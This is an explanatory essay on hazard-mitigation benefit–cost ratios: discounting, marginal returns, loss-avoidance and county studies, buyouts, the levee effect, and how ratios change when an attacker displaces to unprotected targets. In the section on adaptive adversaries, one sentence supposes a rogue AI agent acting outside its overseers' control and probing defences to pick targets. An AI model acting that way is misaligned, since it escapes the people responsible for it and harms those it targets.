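# Benefit–cost evidence for hazard mitigation, and whether it carries over to adversaries that adapt

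## What does it mean to say that a dollar of mitigation saves several dollars?

Hazard mitigation is money spent before a disaster to reduce the damage it will do. Examples include raising a house above flood level, bracing a building against earthquakes, clearing dry brush from around a town and moving homes off a flood plain. Mitigation has usually received less money than disaster relief. Between 1988 and 2001, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs disaster relief in the United States, spent about $28 billion on recovery and about $2.6 billion on mitigation, according to *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Disaster Mitigation*, a review by the economist Ganderton of how analysts value such spending.

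People who want to shift that balance tend to cite a ratio. The best-known ratios come from the US National Institute of Building Sciences (NIBS), whose *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) reports savings of four, six or eleven dollars per dollar spent, depending on the measure. FEMA told Indiana homeowners after the storms of August 2026 that a dollar saves about six, according to the Chicago Crusader's *FEMA Offers Indiana Homeowners Tips and Assistance to Reduce Future Storm Damage* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce and the insurer Allstate claim up to $33, compared with $13 in 2024, according to Nibbelin's *Resilience Investment Payoffs Outpace Future Costs More Than 30 Times*. These figures are too far apart to all measure the same thing. Each depends on which losses the analyst counts, over how many years and at what discount rate, so a ratio means little to a reader who doesn't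 know those choices.

### The formula

A benefit–cost ratio is the present value of losses avoided divided by the present value of what the measure costs. For one site and one kind of event it comes to this:

**Benefit–cost ratio = (annual probability × loss × share of loss prevented × present-value factor) / cost**

Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected annual loss. If several events are possible, the analyst multiplies the yearly probability of each by its loss and adds the results. A site with a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million flood and a 10% chance of a $2 million one has an expected annual loss of $1.2 million, although no single year will cost that amount.

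If we count only the large flood, the site has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million, so its expected annual loss is $1 million. A flood wall that costs $3 million and lasts 30 years prevents 90% of the damage, which saves an average of $0.9 million a year. Future savings are worth less than present ones, and at a discount rate of 3%, 30 years of savings are worth about 20 times one year's saving. The benefit is therefore about $18 million, and the benefit–cost ratio is about 6.

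"Saves six dollars" is thus an average over possible futures. The chance that the flood comes at least once in 30 years is about 26%. In roughly three cases out of four, the owner spends $3 million on a wall that never holds back a flood. In the rest, the wall prevents at least $90 million of damage. A government that builds hundreds of walls on different rivers can expect a result near the average, but the owner of a single wall can't.

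The savings from mitigation cannot be observed directly. They are the difference between the losses in a disaster with the protection and the losses in the same disaster without it, and only one of the two happens. Ganderton describes two ways to estimate them. An analyst can compare similar communities that went through the same disaster with and without the protection, which gives a measured (ex post) estimate, or simulate the damage with physical models, which gives a modelled (ex ante) one.

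### Discounting

The present-value factor greatly affects the answer. A benefit that arrives t years from now is worth 1/(1 + r)^t of its face value today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits are marked down. *Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Wodajo, Wielgus and Grasso, 2025), a guide for staff of the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, tabulates these factors. At 3%, a dollar of avoided damage is worth 74 cents today if it is ten years away and 41 cents if it is thirty years away. At 7%, those values fall to 51 cents and 13 cents. The thirty yearly factors add up to about 19.6 at 3%, which the example rounds to 20, and about 12.4 at 7%.

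At 7%, the flood wall's ratio falls from 6 to 3.7. NIBS used a discount rate of 2.2% and, for buildings, a life of 75 years, which gives a present-value factor of nearly 37. With those assumptions, the same wall, facing the same flood risk, would have a ratio of 11 if it lasted 75 years without further expense.

Economists have not agreed on the right discount rate. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for federal agencies, derived 3% from the rate at which society trades consumption now for consumption later. It derived 7% from the average pre-tax return on private investment, reasoning that public projects displace private ones. A rate of zero would give future generations the same weight as the present one. Ganderton cites a survey of 2,160 economists in which only 49 favoured zero or less and the mean answer was about 4%.

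The choice of discount rate decides which projects get built. FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* requires a ratio of at least 1.0 for federal mitigation grants. In 2024 FEMA cut its discount rate from 7% to 3.1%, with the stated aim of helping states and localities meet that requirement. OMB put the rate back to 7% in April 2025. A project with thirty years of even benefits and a ratio of 1.5 at the lower rate has a ratio just under 1 at the higher one, so it no longer qualifies.

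### The average dollar and the next dollar

A ratio of 6 for the whole wall does not mean that each of the three million dollars saves six. The first courses of a flood wall stop the common floods, and the upper ones matter only in rare floods. Suppose the $100 million site could have a lower or a higher wall, with these results:

| Total spending | Share of loss prevented | Total benefit | Average ratio | Ratio of the latest $1 million | Net benefit |
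|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 60% | $12 million | 12 | 12 | $11 million |
| $2 million | 85% | $17 million | 8.5 | 5 | $15 million |
| $3 million | 90% | $18 million | 6 | 1 | $15 million |
| $4 million | 92% | $18.4 million | 4.6 | 0.4 | $14.4 million |

The third million dollars only breaks even, and the fourth loses 60 cents on the dollar, yet the project as a whole still has an average ratio of 4.6. Someone deciding whether to build higher needs the marginal ratio, the benefit–cost ratio of the next dollar or the next protected site. NIBS calculated this for new buildings that exceed the building code, looking for the level of design at which the last improvement still paid for itself, but the headline ratios are averages.

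The same gap exists between sites. A sensible programme starts with the houses that flood most often, so the remaining houses have lower expected annual losses and lower benefit–cost ratios. NIBS's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) reports national averages, and the ratios vary from place to place. Its figure of six dollars saved per dollar spent covers 23 years of federal grants, many of which went to buying out or demolishing flood-prone buildings, so it may be a poor guide to the return on an Indiana homeowner's sump pump. NIBS has itself complained that people cited the ratio of four from its first study, in 2005, in support of every kind of mitigation, although that ratio covered only FEMA's grants.

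### Savings to whom?

NIBS computes its ratios "at the societal level". Its benefits include avoided deaths, injuries and cases of post-traumatic stress, less lost business, less lost service from fire stations and hospitals, and lower spending on repairs to buildings and their contents, shelter for displaced households, insurance overheads, and search and rescue. Most of these gains don't appear in a public budget. A government that pays for a flood wall will receive some of the $18 million, but the rest will go to others, such as shopkeepers who can stay open and families who keep their furniture.

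Suppose the government pays the full $3 million, and would otherwise have borne a quarter of the flood damage through aid and repairs to public property. It saves $4.5 million, for a fiscal ratio of 1.5. If it would have borne only a tenth, it saves $1.8 million and loses $1.2 million overall, even though the project still returns six to one for society. Officials therefore can't use the social ratio to predict the effect on the budget.

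Disaster aid complicates the accounts further because it transfers money from taxpayers to victims, so one side's gain cancels the other's loss. As Ganderton explains, a social calculation should include only the cost of administering the transfer. A fiscal calculation includes the full payment, so a claim that mitigation "saves taxpayers money" needs separate evidence. Some exists for property buyouts. FEMA has spent more than $6 billion since the late 1980s to buy and clear more than 53,000 properties in risky areas. Grist's *FEMA's disaster buyout program is working* reports a study by the environmental economist Rachel Young, who found that the federal spending tends to pay for itself through fewer claims and lower disaster costs. That means a fiscal ratio of about one or better, which is a good result for a public programme but a much more modest claim than six to one.

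### A high ratio and a large gain

The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of a project, whereas net benefit (the present value of benefits minus that of costs) does. In the NIBS figures for building one year's new homes above code, protection against hurricane surge has a ratio of 7 and protection against river floods a ratio of 5. But the surge measures cost $10 million and save $70 million, while the river measures cost $910 million and save $4.3 billion. The river measures therefore have more than fifty times the net benefit, despite their lower ratio.

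For this reason OMB tells agencies not to rely on ratios alone. Wodajo and colleagues repeat this advice, but recommend the ratio when a fixed budget must cover several projects. Even then, Ganderton would rank projects by net benefit and work down the list until the money runs out. That rule can select the wrong projects. For example, a $3 million budget could pay either for the flood wall, which has a net benefit of $15 million, or for drainage valves at thirty other sites, each of which costs $100,000 and saves $1.5 million. The wall ranks first by net benefit because one valve nets only $1.4 million, but the thirty valves together net $42 million. The wall would be the better choice if only one site needed a valve.

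Two studies of identical walls can report different benefit–cost ratios if they count harms differently. Say the wall also does $1 million of harm by cutting a street off from the river. Subtracting the harm from the benefits gives a ratio of 17/3, or 5.7, while adding it to the costs gives 18/4, or 4.5. The net benefit is $14 million either way. Wodajo and colleagues would subtract the harm from the benefits and keep the denominator for the cost of building and running the project.

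### A threat that does not react

All of this arithmetic assumes that the wall doesn't change the annual probability of a flood. The chance of a flood reaching the site is 1% a year with or without the wall. Ganderton's rule for attributing benefits to a project includes the phrase "holding all other things constant", and those things include the behaviour of the hazard.

For natural hazards this is close to the truth. Floods and earthquakes are no more likely to strike a building because it is unprotected. A levee is a partial exception because it can raise the water on the opposite bank, but an engineer can calculate where that water will go. People do respond to protection. Ganderton notes that a flood scheme can draw new businesses into an area they used to avoid, and he credits the scheme with that growth. The growth also leaves more to lose if a flood overtops the wall. That changes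 the loss term in the formula, but not the chance of heavy rain upstream.

The assumption fails for an adaptive adversary, a threat that observes or tests defences and changes its target, method or effort in response. Terrorists and thieves are familiar examples, and a rogue AI agent, an AI system that acts on its own to pursue goals, outside the control of those responsible for it, might be another. Against such a threat, the probability of attack at every site, walled or not, depends on what the defender has protected. A benefit–cost ratio calculated as if the threat does not react is called a static ratio.

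A static ratio can be too high or too low. If the attacker responds to the wall by moving to an equally valuable neighbour, society has spent $3 million and prevented no loss, although the owner still gets a large return. If the attacker gives up instead, the wall prevents the whole loss rather than 90% of it, and a ratio of 6 is too low. The question is how much of the return on mitigation against floods, storms, earthquakes and fires carries over to attackers who choose their targets, and which kinds of protection keep their value when attackers adapt.

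## Do other studies and real disasters confirm NIBS's ratios?

NIBS's ratios are modelled estimates. Most estimates based on actual losses also show that mitigation against floods and storms saves more than it costs. But the estimated returns range from 20 cents to $15 per dollar spent, and much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and for how long.

### After the storm

The most direct check is to wait for a disaster and work out what the protected buildings would have lost without protection, which FEMA calls a loss-avoidance study. After Hurricane Harvey flooded the Texas coast in 2017, FEMA looked at more than 1,600 properties in the flooded area that it had spent $205 million to raise or buy out. *Disaster Resilience* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that FEMA estimated this work had avoided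 more than $330 million of damage. The damage avoided in this one storm was about $1.60 for each dollar spent.

However, FEMA had spent about $555 million on such work at 4,386 properties across Texas, and Harvey's water never reached most of them. Across all that spending, the work returned about 60 cents per dollar in that storm. Neither figure is a lifetime ratio, because the same sites will face other floods.

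A ratio calculated after a single disaster can be misleading. The flood wall from the earlier example has a ratio of 6 over 30 years. If a flood comes, a loss-avoidance study will show that the wall prevented $90 million of damage for $3 million, a ratio of 30. But there is a three in four chance that no flood comes, in which case nobody does a study. GAO similarly warns that FEMA's results don't generalise to projects that no disaster has reached.

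Florida's emergency managers partly avoided this problem after Hurricane Matthew in 2016 by looking at all 136 mitigation projects in the storm's area. Only 40 prevented any damage. Those 40 cost $19.2 million and avoided an estimated $81.1 million in damage, or about $4.20 per dollar spent. Across all 136 projects, the state put the average return from that one storm at 97%.

Loss-avoidance studies use a flood that happened instead of an estimated flood probability, but they still rely on a model to estimate the damage per foot of water. FEMA had to simulate what a flood would have done to houses that were no longer there, and for Texas it assumed that every property was a one-storey house worth $184,871.

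FEMA also chose a narrow set of disasters. Of its 22 loss-avoidance studies between 2000 and 2020, 15 dealt with floods, six with hurricanes and one with a tornado. None dealt with earthquakes, wildfires or winter storms, although wildfires made up almost 8% of declared disasters in that period and winter storms almost 10%. FEMA officials told GAO that data on other hazards were harder to get. In September 2022 they finished a plan for more studies covering more types of hazard, and GAO then closed its recommendation.

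### Comparing counties

Economists can include places that received little or no money by following many counties over many years. If mitigation works, counties that spent more should later lose less than they otherwise would have.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, related disaster damage in US counties to federal preparedness spending there over the previous two presidential election cycles. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected the whole country. They estimated that 1% more preparedness spending reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Since 1% of the spending was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, each dollar saved $7.37 in a single cycle. Assuming that the protection wears out at 6% a year and applying a 4% interest rate, they calculated a present value of about $15 per dollar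 spent.

People often quote the $15 figure without its margin of error. Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the one-cycle figure, and that range excludes uncertainty about how long the protection lasts. They also warn that their estimate is an average return, and that the marginal return will be somewhat lower if the government already funds the most urgent projects.

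Mitigation money also tends to follow disasters, which can make grants look more effective than they are. A county that has just had a terrible flood gets grants, but its next few years would usually be quieter even without them. When Healy and Malhotra controlled for earlier damage and relief spending, the estimated effect fell from 0.134% to 0.106%, so some of the apparent benefit had come from this pattern.

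*The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses* (Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber, 2017) covers 651 counties along the Atlantic coast between 1989 and 2009. It estimates that 1% more annual spending on risk reduction and warning before disasters cut hurricane damage by 0.21%, while 1% more on recovery and clean-up cut it by 0.12%. These percentages aren't benefit–cost ratios, because 1% of a small budget is less money than 1% of a large one. If recovery spending were ten times mitigation spending, a dollar of mitigation would prevent about 17 times as much damage as a dollar of recovery.

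The sample included only counties with hurricane losses at least once in those two decades, so the result may not hold for counties where hurricanes are rare. The recovery spending figure is also less certain than the mitigation figure, because Healy and Malhotra found no significant effect of relief spending on later damage.

Petkov (2021), in *Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation*, converts the result of Davlasheridze and colleagues into savings of $1.15 per dollar, but notes that they compared spending accumulated over many years with losses in a single year. The return is excellent if the $1.15 is saved every year but poor if it is saved only once, years later, so the figure can't be compared directly with Healy and Malhotra's $7.37.

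Petkov's own working paper covers 904 counties in 14 coastal states from 2000 to 2020. He matched counties that spent a lot on mitigation with counties that spent less but had similar population, economic development and weather risk. He estimated weather risk with a machine-learning model of storm frequency and exposed buildings. A dollar of spending reduced losses by $1.13 over the next five years and by almost $3 over twenty. Unlike the earlier researchers, he included what counties spent from their own budgets, which was about half of the total.

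Petkov also built a new record of losses using data on federal aid, disaster loans, repairs to public property and flood insurance claims. Earlier county studies used a national database that divides a storm's losses equally among the counties in a forecast zone, so it can assign damage to a county that suffered none. Petkov's record omits damage that owners repaired with their own money or private insurance. His measure of county spending includes irrigation and soil conservation, which may have little to do with disasters.

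Petkov's average estimate looks more reliable than the estimates for subgroups. Petkov finds savings of $57 per dollar for federal projects in high-risk counties and $9 for county-funded projects in medium-risk ones, yet additional spending as a whole does not reduce losses in high-risk counties. It is hard to see why a federal dollar there would save nearly twenty times as much as the average dollar. Noise in small groups of counties is a likelier explanation.

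### What people pay for protection

House prices provide a check that needs no damage model. Dundas (2017), in *Benefits and ancillary costs of natural infrastructure*, used prices on the New Jersey coast to value constructed sand dunes. He studied Long Beach Island, an 18-mile barrier island where some communities received federally funded dunes and their neighbours did not take part, according to *Coastal infrastructure* (2017), a notice from CEnREP, a research centre at North Carolina State University. He found that the dunes raised coastal house prices by about 3.6%.

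Petkov estimates that a dune system costing $261 million raised house prices by a total of $170 million, or 65 cents per dollar spent. By a narrower measure, the dunes saved the government $46 million in liabilities after Hurricane Sandy, or less than 20 cents per dollar spent.

Neither number shows that the dunes were a bad investment. The $46 million covers only one hurricane and one beneficiary. House prices reflect only what owners expect to gain themselves, so a buyer who expects insurance or federal aid to pay for flood damage will offer little extra for a dune. A dune can also block the view of the sea, which lowers the price. Petkov cites a more extreme case: New Orleans residents valued a $10 billion levee against the strongest hurricanes at $118 million, about one cent per dollar of its cost. A survey of what people would pay can't show whether they underestimated rare disasters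 or the levee would cost more than it is worth.

### Buying people out

The measured evidence on property buyouts is more favourable. Rachel Young found that they tend to pay for themselves in the federal budget alone, without counting most of society's savings. She compared owners who accepted a FEMA buyout with others whom disasters had affected similarly. Participants were about 20 percentage points more likely to move in the first five years, Grist reports, and a somewhat smaller difference lasted at least 15 years. Participants also tended to move to lower-risk places.

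The savings depend on where people move next, and Young's favourable verdict is conditional on their moving to less risky properties. If a family sells a house on one flood plain and buys another on the next, the government has cleared one risky plot but may end up paying the same family's claims elsewhere. The effect was about 18 points in neighbourhoods with smaller Black populations but only 6 in majority-Black ones. The average payment in majority-Black neighbourhoods was also less than half that in neighbourhoods with a high share of white residents.

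Buyouts are voluntary, so the comparison is imperfect. Some owners who accept an offer would have moved without FEMA's money. But demolishing the house prevents later damage to it either way.

A modelled estimate for the same kind of measure is much higher. Scientific American's *Removing 1 Million Homes from Flood Zones Could Save $1 Trillion* puts the savings at $1 million per home. FEMA has spent an average of about $113,000 per buyout, so at that price the modelled ratio would be almost nine. Young's result is closer to one, but much of the difference may arise because one figure counts savings to society and the other counts savings to the federal budget.

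### The Congressional Budget Office's recalculation

Another way to test a modelled ratio is to recalculate it. In *Potential Cost Savings from the Pre-Disaster Mitigation Program*, written for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Beider (2007) recalculated NIBS's 2005 estimates with two changes.

NIBS had discounted property losses at 2% a year but had not discounted deaths and injuries, on the view that a life saved in thirty years matters as much as one saved today. Beider discounted both, arguing that otherwise postponing a life-saving project would always look better, because the delayed project would save as many lives and cost less in today's money.

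Beider also replaced NIBS's simple average of project ratios with a dollar-weighted one. Suppose that a $1 million project has a ratio of 10 and a $9 million project has a ratio of 1. The simple average is 5.5. But the two projects together cost $10 million and save $19 million, so the dollar-weighted average is 1.9.

| Hazard | NIBS, 2005 | After discounting deaths and injuries | After dollar weighting as well | The same at a 7% discount rate |
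|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Wind | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Earthquake | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The ratios for floods and wind held up well. Their larger weakness is their sensitivity to the discount rate, since a rate of 7% more than halves them. Beider estimated that $494 million of projects under FEMA's new programme of pre-disaster grants would save $1.6 billion, or about $3 per dollar spent. The estimate used the adjusted ratios for the more common hazards and the grant applications for the less common ones.

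The earthquake figure is much less certain. At the same 7% discount rate, FEMA's grant applications implied a ratio of 5.0, more than ten times the NIBS-based one. Beider thought the true value probably lay between 0.9 and 5.0. NIBS had sampled only 25 earthquake projects, two of them with particularly small effects, and the benefit of bracing a building depends heavily on how many people are inside when an earthquake hits. FEMA's staff also warned that they were still revising the earthquake models used in the applications.

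Beider was also more cautious about savings to the federal budget. He estimated that the projects would lower federal spending by $10 million to $20 million a year for 50 years. At his preferred discount rate of 2.5%, those savings have a present value of $280 million to $570 million, against $310 million in federal grants, for a fiscal ratio of 0.9 to 1.8. NIBS's 2005 study had claimed 3.7 for its own set of grants. Beider also pointed out that states and towns might have built some of these projects without federal help, in which case the grants achieved less than the projects did. But a grant might also lead a town to do more.

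### Why the published ratios differ so much

Mechler reviewed studies from around the world in *Reviewing estimates of the economic efficiency of disaster risk management* (2016) and found that benefits averaged about four times costs, though he described the evidence as limited. He concentrated on studies that weighted losses by their probability, because assuming the disaster will happen overstates the return.

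Individual ratios vary enormously around the average. The supplement to Mechler's review lists ratios from 0.04, at the low end for flood-proofing houses in India, to 559, for early-warning systems in Asia. The analysts who calculated the 559 figure did not discount future costs or benefits. In NIBS's 2005 study, the ratios for wind projects ranged from 0.05 to 50.

Some of the variation in these ratios reflects real differences between places and buildings. In Bogotá, analysts estimated that earthquake retrofits had a 73% chance of repaying their cost in health buildings, 44% in schools and 12% in administrative offices. But the ratio for a given project also depends on what the analyst counts and assumes. In Istanbul, the benefits of retrofitting buildings exceed the costs only if the analyst counts the lives saved. Planting mangroves to protect Vietnam's sea dykes has a ratio between 3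 and 69, or between 29 and 105 if the analyst adds the value of the carbon the trees absorb. Those last figures also assume a disaster strikes every ten years.

The estimates discussed above differ in similar ways:

| Estimate | Saved per dollar | What the analysts counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA's grant applications in 2019 (GAO) | $1.70 | Mainly direct losses | Life of the project |
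| Raised or bought-out houses in Texas (GAO) | $1.60 | Buildings, contents and the cost of displacement | One hurricane |
| Pre-disaster grants (Beider) | $3.20 | Property and casualties, sometimes business interruption | Life of the project, often 50 years or more |
| Federal preparedness (Healy and Malhotra) | $7.37 or about $15 | Disaster damage in each county | One election cycle, or all later years |
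| Federal and county spending (Petkov) | $1.13 or almost $3 | Losses in federal aid, loan and insurance records | Five years or twenty |
| Dunes in New Jersey (Dundas, converted by Petkov) | $0.20 or $0.65 | Government liabilities, or gains in house prices | One hurricane, or as long as buyers look ahead |
| US Chamber of Commerce and Allstate (Nibbelin) | $13 in 2024, up to $33 in 2025 | Avoided economic costs, including lost output | Modelled scenarios |

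FEMA's $1.70 is low largely because of how benefits were estimated. Its analysts used a 7% discount rate at the time and left out indirect losses, such as those of a factory whose supplier has flooded. FEMA officials also acknowledged to GAO that applicants may stop entering benefits once they reach the benefit–cost ratio of 1.0 they need to qualify.

The Chamber of Commerce's figures, by contrast, are too high to predict what an ordinary project will return. The estimated return rose to two and a half times its earlier level between 2024 and 2025, and mitigation can't have improved that much in a year. For the later figure, the researchers modelled scenarios for hurricanes, tornadoes, wildfires, droughts and floods and compared economic losses under high and low investment. According to Nibbelin, they estimated that investing more in hurricane-prone areas could save over 70,000 jobs and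 $13.2 billion. A scenario that assumes the hurricane arrives gives a return like the flood wall's 30, and the analyst must still multiply it by the chance of the hurricane to get a return like the wall's 6. The later figure is also a best case, stated as "up to" $33. The sponsors also have an interest in the answer, since Allstate pays claims when houses are damaged.

### Which projects get studied

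Shreve and Kelman (2014), in *Does mitigation save?*, collected case studies of every kind of hazard and found many that supported mitigation. They also found that the analysts seldom included sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer holds. Beider's table shows why these are needed, since a different official discount rate lowers the ratio for flood projects from 4.6 to 2.0. Shreve and Kelman also found no serious treatment of climate change, how long the benefits last, or the harm that protection can do.

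Aktion Deutschland Hilft (2021), an alliance of German relief organisations, found a similar pattern in a larger set of studies. Of the 157 case studies it assessed, 139 (89%) reported benefits above costs, though it acknowledged that the quality of their methods was often low. That percentage is a poor estimate of the chance that a new project's benefits will exceed its costs, because the projects were not a random sample. Agencies usually reject proposals that look unprofitable, and projects that are never built don't appear in the results.

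Choosing projects by their estimated ratio also inflates the average estimate among those chosen. If twenty projects would each return 90 cents per dollar, and applicants overestimate half of them by 30% and underestimate the rest by 30%, the ten overestimated projects show a ratio of 1.17 and qualify for funding, while the other ten drop out. The agency's records then show a programme whose benefits exceed its costs, although every project in it returns less than it costs. Measuring the benefits after construction could reveal this, but few projects are ever measured.

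Those who run or pay for projects also have reasons to publish their successes. The international Red Cross federation, which supports such work, reported a ratio of 52 for mangrove planting in Vietnam. Some published studies do report unfavourable results. The supplement to Mechler's review includes a study of school retrofits across Latin America that found them worth their cost in three countries but not in seven others. Another study put the ratio for hurricane protection of Florida houses at 0.4 to 1.7, even in the most vulnerable regions. Selection probably makes the average ratio too high, though nobody has shown by how much.

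### The levee effect

People also adapt to protection by building more behind levees, so a flood that overtops one can destroy more. This is called the levee effect.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the loss the levee prevents. If it prevents a share s of the expected annual loss, and the property behind it grows to g times its former value because of the levee, the loss that remains is:

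**Remaining expected annual loss = g × (1 − s) × original expected annual loss**

The levee stops reducing losses when g reaches 1/(1 − s). To reach that point, property would have to grow tenfold behind the $3 million flood wall, which prevents 90% of the loss, but only 2.5-fold behind the $1 million version, which prevents 60%.

The levee effect lowers the ratios even when growth is more moderate, and it lowers them most for low walls, which have the highest ratios if growth is ignored. If each wall doubles the value of the property behind it, the larger wall's annual savings fall from $0.9 million to $0.8 million, and its ratio falls from 6 to 5.3. The smaller wall's annual savings fall from $0.6 million to $0.2 million, and its ratio falls from 12 to 4.

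An analyst who arrives after the construction boom might see $200 million of property behind the larger wall, calculate that the wall prevents 90% of the damage to it, and report a benefit–cost ratio of 12. That ratio would be misleading because half of the property would not be there without the wall. Loss-avoidance studies of levees can contain the same error because they compare today's buildings with and without protection.

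Besides reduced damage, a full account includes the value of new houses and businesses to the people who use them. But if owners expect the government to pay for their losses, they may build where the total cost of flooding exceeds the value of the location.

The evidence on the size of the effect is weaker than the arithmetic. County studies show only roughly how large it could be. Healy and Malhotra counted all the damage in a county, including damage to anything built after the spending, and still found a saving, so new building did not cancel the benefit within the next few years. But the spending they studied covered many kinds of preparedness, including some, such as raising houses or training firefighters, that do not open a flood plain to developers. Petkov studied a longer period, which should suit the question better, but he measured losses relative to each county's economy. If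 protection attracts business, the economy grows along with the losses, and his measure misses part of the effect.

The supplement to Mechler's review lists one study of an embankment in India that looked at its past performance and counted its harms as well as its benefits. The study found a benefit–cost ratio of 0.9 at a 12% discount rate, which means the embankment's costs and harms outweighed its benefits even though it prevented floods. Because the ratio combines all the harms, we can't tell how much was due to new building.

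Building rules can limit the damage. After Harvey, engineers working for FEMA found that insurance claims averaged about $175,000 for Texas buildings that predated their local floodplain regulations and about $87,000 for those built afterward, according to GAO. The newer buildings may have differed in other ways, but if the regulations account for the difference, new property behind a levee adds only about half as much to the loss when it follows such rules. Buyouts largely avoid the problem when the land becomes open space, because nobody can build on it again.

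### How far the natural-hazard evidence reaches

The evidence suggests that well-chosen flood and wind projects return roughly two to five dollars per dollar spent over the life of the project. The upper part of that range assumes a low discount rate. At 7%, two dollars is more realistic. Petkov's estimate of almost $3 over twenty years is the best empirical support for this range, because he compared places of similar risk and didn't rely on an engineering model of damage.

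The agreement between the reviews is weaker support than it looks. Mechler's average ratio of four includes NIBS's 2005 study, and Beider's ratio of three comes largely from reworking that study. The earlier county studies all used the same database of losses. Because all these results draw on a small body of evidence, they would share any error in it.

The ratios for earthquakes and wildfires warrant more caution. An earthquake ratio that could be 0.9 or 5.0 is little help in deciding whether to brace a particular building. By 2020, FEMA had not checked its wildfire projects against any real fire. Averages for past projects also don't show what a larger budget would return.

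The measured estimates also depend on the hazard not shifting towards less protected places. Petkov and Dundas both judged protected places by comparing them with less protected ones, which works for hurricanes because a dune in one community doesn't divert the storm to another. If it did, losses in the community without a dune would rise, the gap between the two would widen, and the researcher would report a large saving even if total losses hadn't fallen.

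## What happens to the ratio when the threat chooses its target?

Suppose there are ten sites like the flood-wall site. Each has $100 million to lose, a 1% yearly chance of a flood, and the option of a $3 million wall that stops 90% of the damage. Every wall has a benefit–cost ratio of 6, no matter how many of the other sites have walls.

Now suppose the threat is an attacker who strikes once every ten years on average and always picks the site where an attack will do the most damage. Without walls, the expected annual loss is still $10 million. The first nine walls don't reduce it, because the attacker can always choose a site without a wall and do $100 million of damage there. Once all ten sites have walls, an attack can do only $10 million of damage, so the expected annual loss falls to $1 million. The tenth wall therefore saves $9 million a year, or $180 million over its life, and has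 a ratio of 60.

The average ratio is still 6, since ten walls cost $30 million and save $180 million. But a government that overlooks one site spends $27 million and saves nothing. This is a weakest-link problem, because the total loss depends on the least protected target rather than on average protection. US customs officials faced a version of this problem when they began to screen containers at foreign ports that shipped 80% of the containers entering the country. Bier (2005) points out in *Choosing What to Protect* that this screening might achieve nothing if attackers could switch to the ports that shipped the other 20%, unless officials also screened risky shipments from those ports.

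### Sites of unequal value

Real targets differ in value, so an attacker who has to move usually does somewhat less damage. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of $100 million at the first of the ten sites, $90 million at the second, and so on down to $10 million at the last. Without walls, the attacker always chooses the $100 million site. An analyst who assumed that attacks would stay there would calculate a ratio of 60 for a wall at that site. But once the wall is up, the attacker moves to the $90 million site, so the expected annual loss falls only from $10 million to $9 million and the wall's ratio is about 6.7.

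The second wall makes the attacker switch to the $80 million site. It has the same benefit–cost ratio as the first, and so does every wall through the ninth. The tenth wall has no benefit, because an attack on the largest site, even with its wall, does at least as much damage as an attack on the smallest site without one.

| Sites with walls | Expected annual loss: floods, equal sites | Attacker, equal sites | Attacker, unequal sites |
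|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $9.1 million | $10 million | $9 million |
| 5 | $5.5 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 9 | $1.9 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 10 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

In 2009, Golany and colleagues contrasted risks that come from chance with risks that come from strategy. The difference matters to a government with a small budget. In the table, a government with $9 million can protect any three of the equal sites against floods and save $54 million, but the same three walls save nothing against the attacker, who can choose an unprotected site instead.

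Lower walls would work better. In the earlier example, a $1 million wall prevented 60% of the loss. Ten of those walls cost $10 million and limit the damage to $40 million wherever the attacker strikes, which saves $120 million, a ratio of 12. Nine of the $3 million walls cost almost three times as much and save nothing. The pattern of nine ratios of zero and one of 60 therefore comes partly from building full-height walls one site at a time.

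The same reasoning applies to unequal sites. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) summarises Powell's (2007) minimax method, which makes the worst available loss as small as the budget allows. For the ten unequal sites, the government would first protect the $100 million site until an attack there would do only $90 million of damage. It would then protect the top two sites until an attack on either would do $80 million, then the top three, and so on. Protecting the first site further on its own would be wasted, because the attacker would switch to the second. Each step lowers the loss per attack by the same $10 million but has to cover one more site, so the marginal benefit–cost ratio falls as the programme grows.

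### Correcting a static ratio

Most static ratios need a correction for displacement, the movement of attacks from protected targets to others. Economists of terrorism call it substitution. A simple version is:

**True ratio = static ratio × (1 − d × r)**

Here d is the share of blocked attacks that move to another target, and r is the damage a moved attack does there divided by the damage the protection averted. With ten equal sites, both are 1 until the last wall goes up, so the true ratio is zero until then. For the $100 million site in the unequal example, d is 1 and r is 0.9, so the static ratio of 60 falls to 6. The exact ratio is 6.7 because an attacker who sees the wall in advance also moves the one attack in ten that would have got past it.

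If moved attacks do as much damage as the ones the protection averted (r = 1), a measure with a static ratio of 6 returns more than it costs until 83% of blocked attacks move. The break-even point is 91% for a static ratio of 11 and 50% for a ratio of 2. A project that barely meets FEMA's minimum of 1.0 falls below break-even if any attacks move. If moved attacks do only half as much damage, a static ratio of 6 falls to 3 when every blocked attack moves.

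The true ratio can also be negative, because r can exceed 1. Attackers may value a target for its fame rather than for the damage they can do. Bier mentions the Statue of Liberty and the castle at Disneyland as places that might attract attackers out of proportion to the harm. For example, an attacker might prefer to destroy a monument worth $50 million rather than a power station worth $100 million. If guards at the monument divert every attack to the power station, r is 2, and a static ratio of 6 becomes −6. The guards would then make the country worse off even if they were unpaid.

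Analysts still use static estimates for attacks. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) presents a model to help Iowa choose among 52 projects against 16 hazards. It assigns yearly probabilities of 2.4% to a bomb attack, 2.1% to a cyberattack, and 45% to a severe flood. Projects reduce the probability or the harm of each hazard by a fixed percentage, and attacks never shift to other targets, so in effect d is zero.

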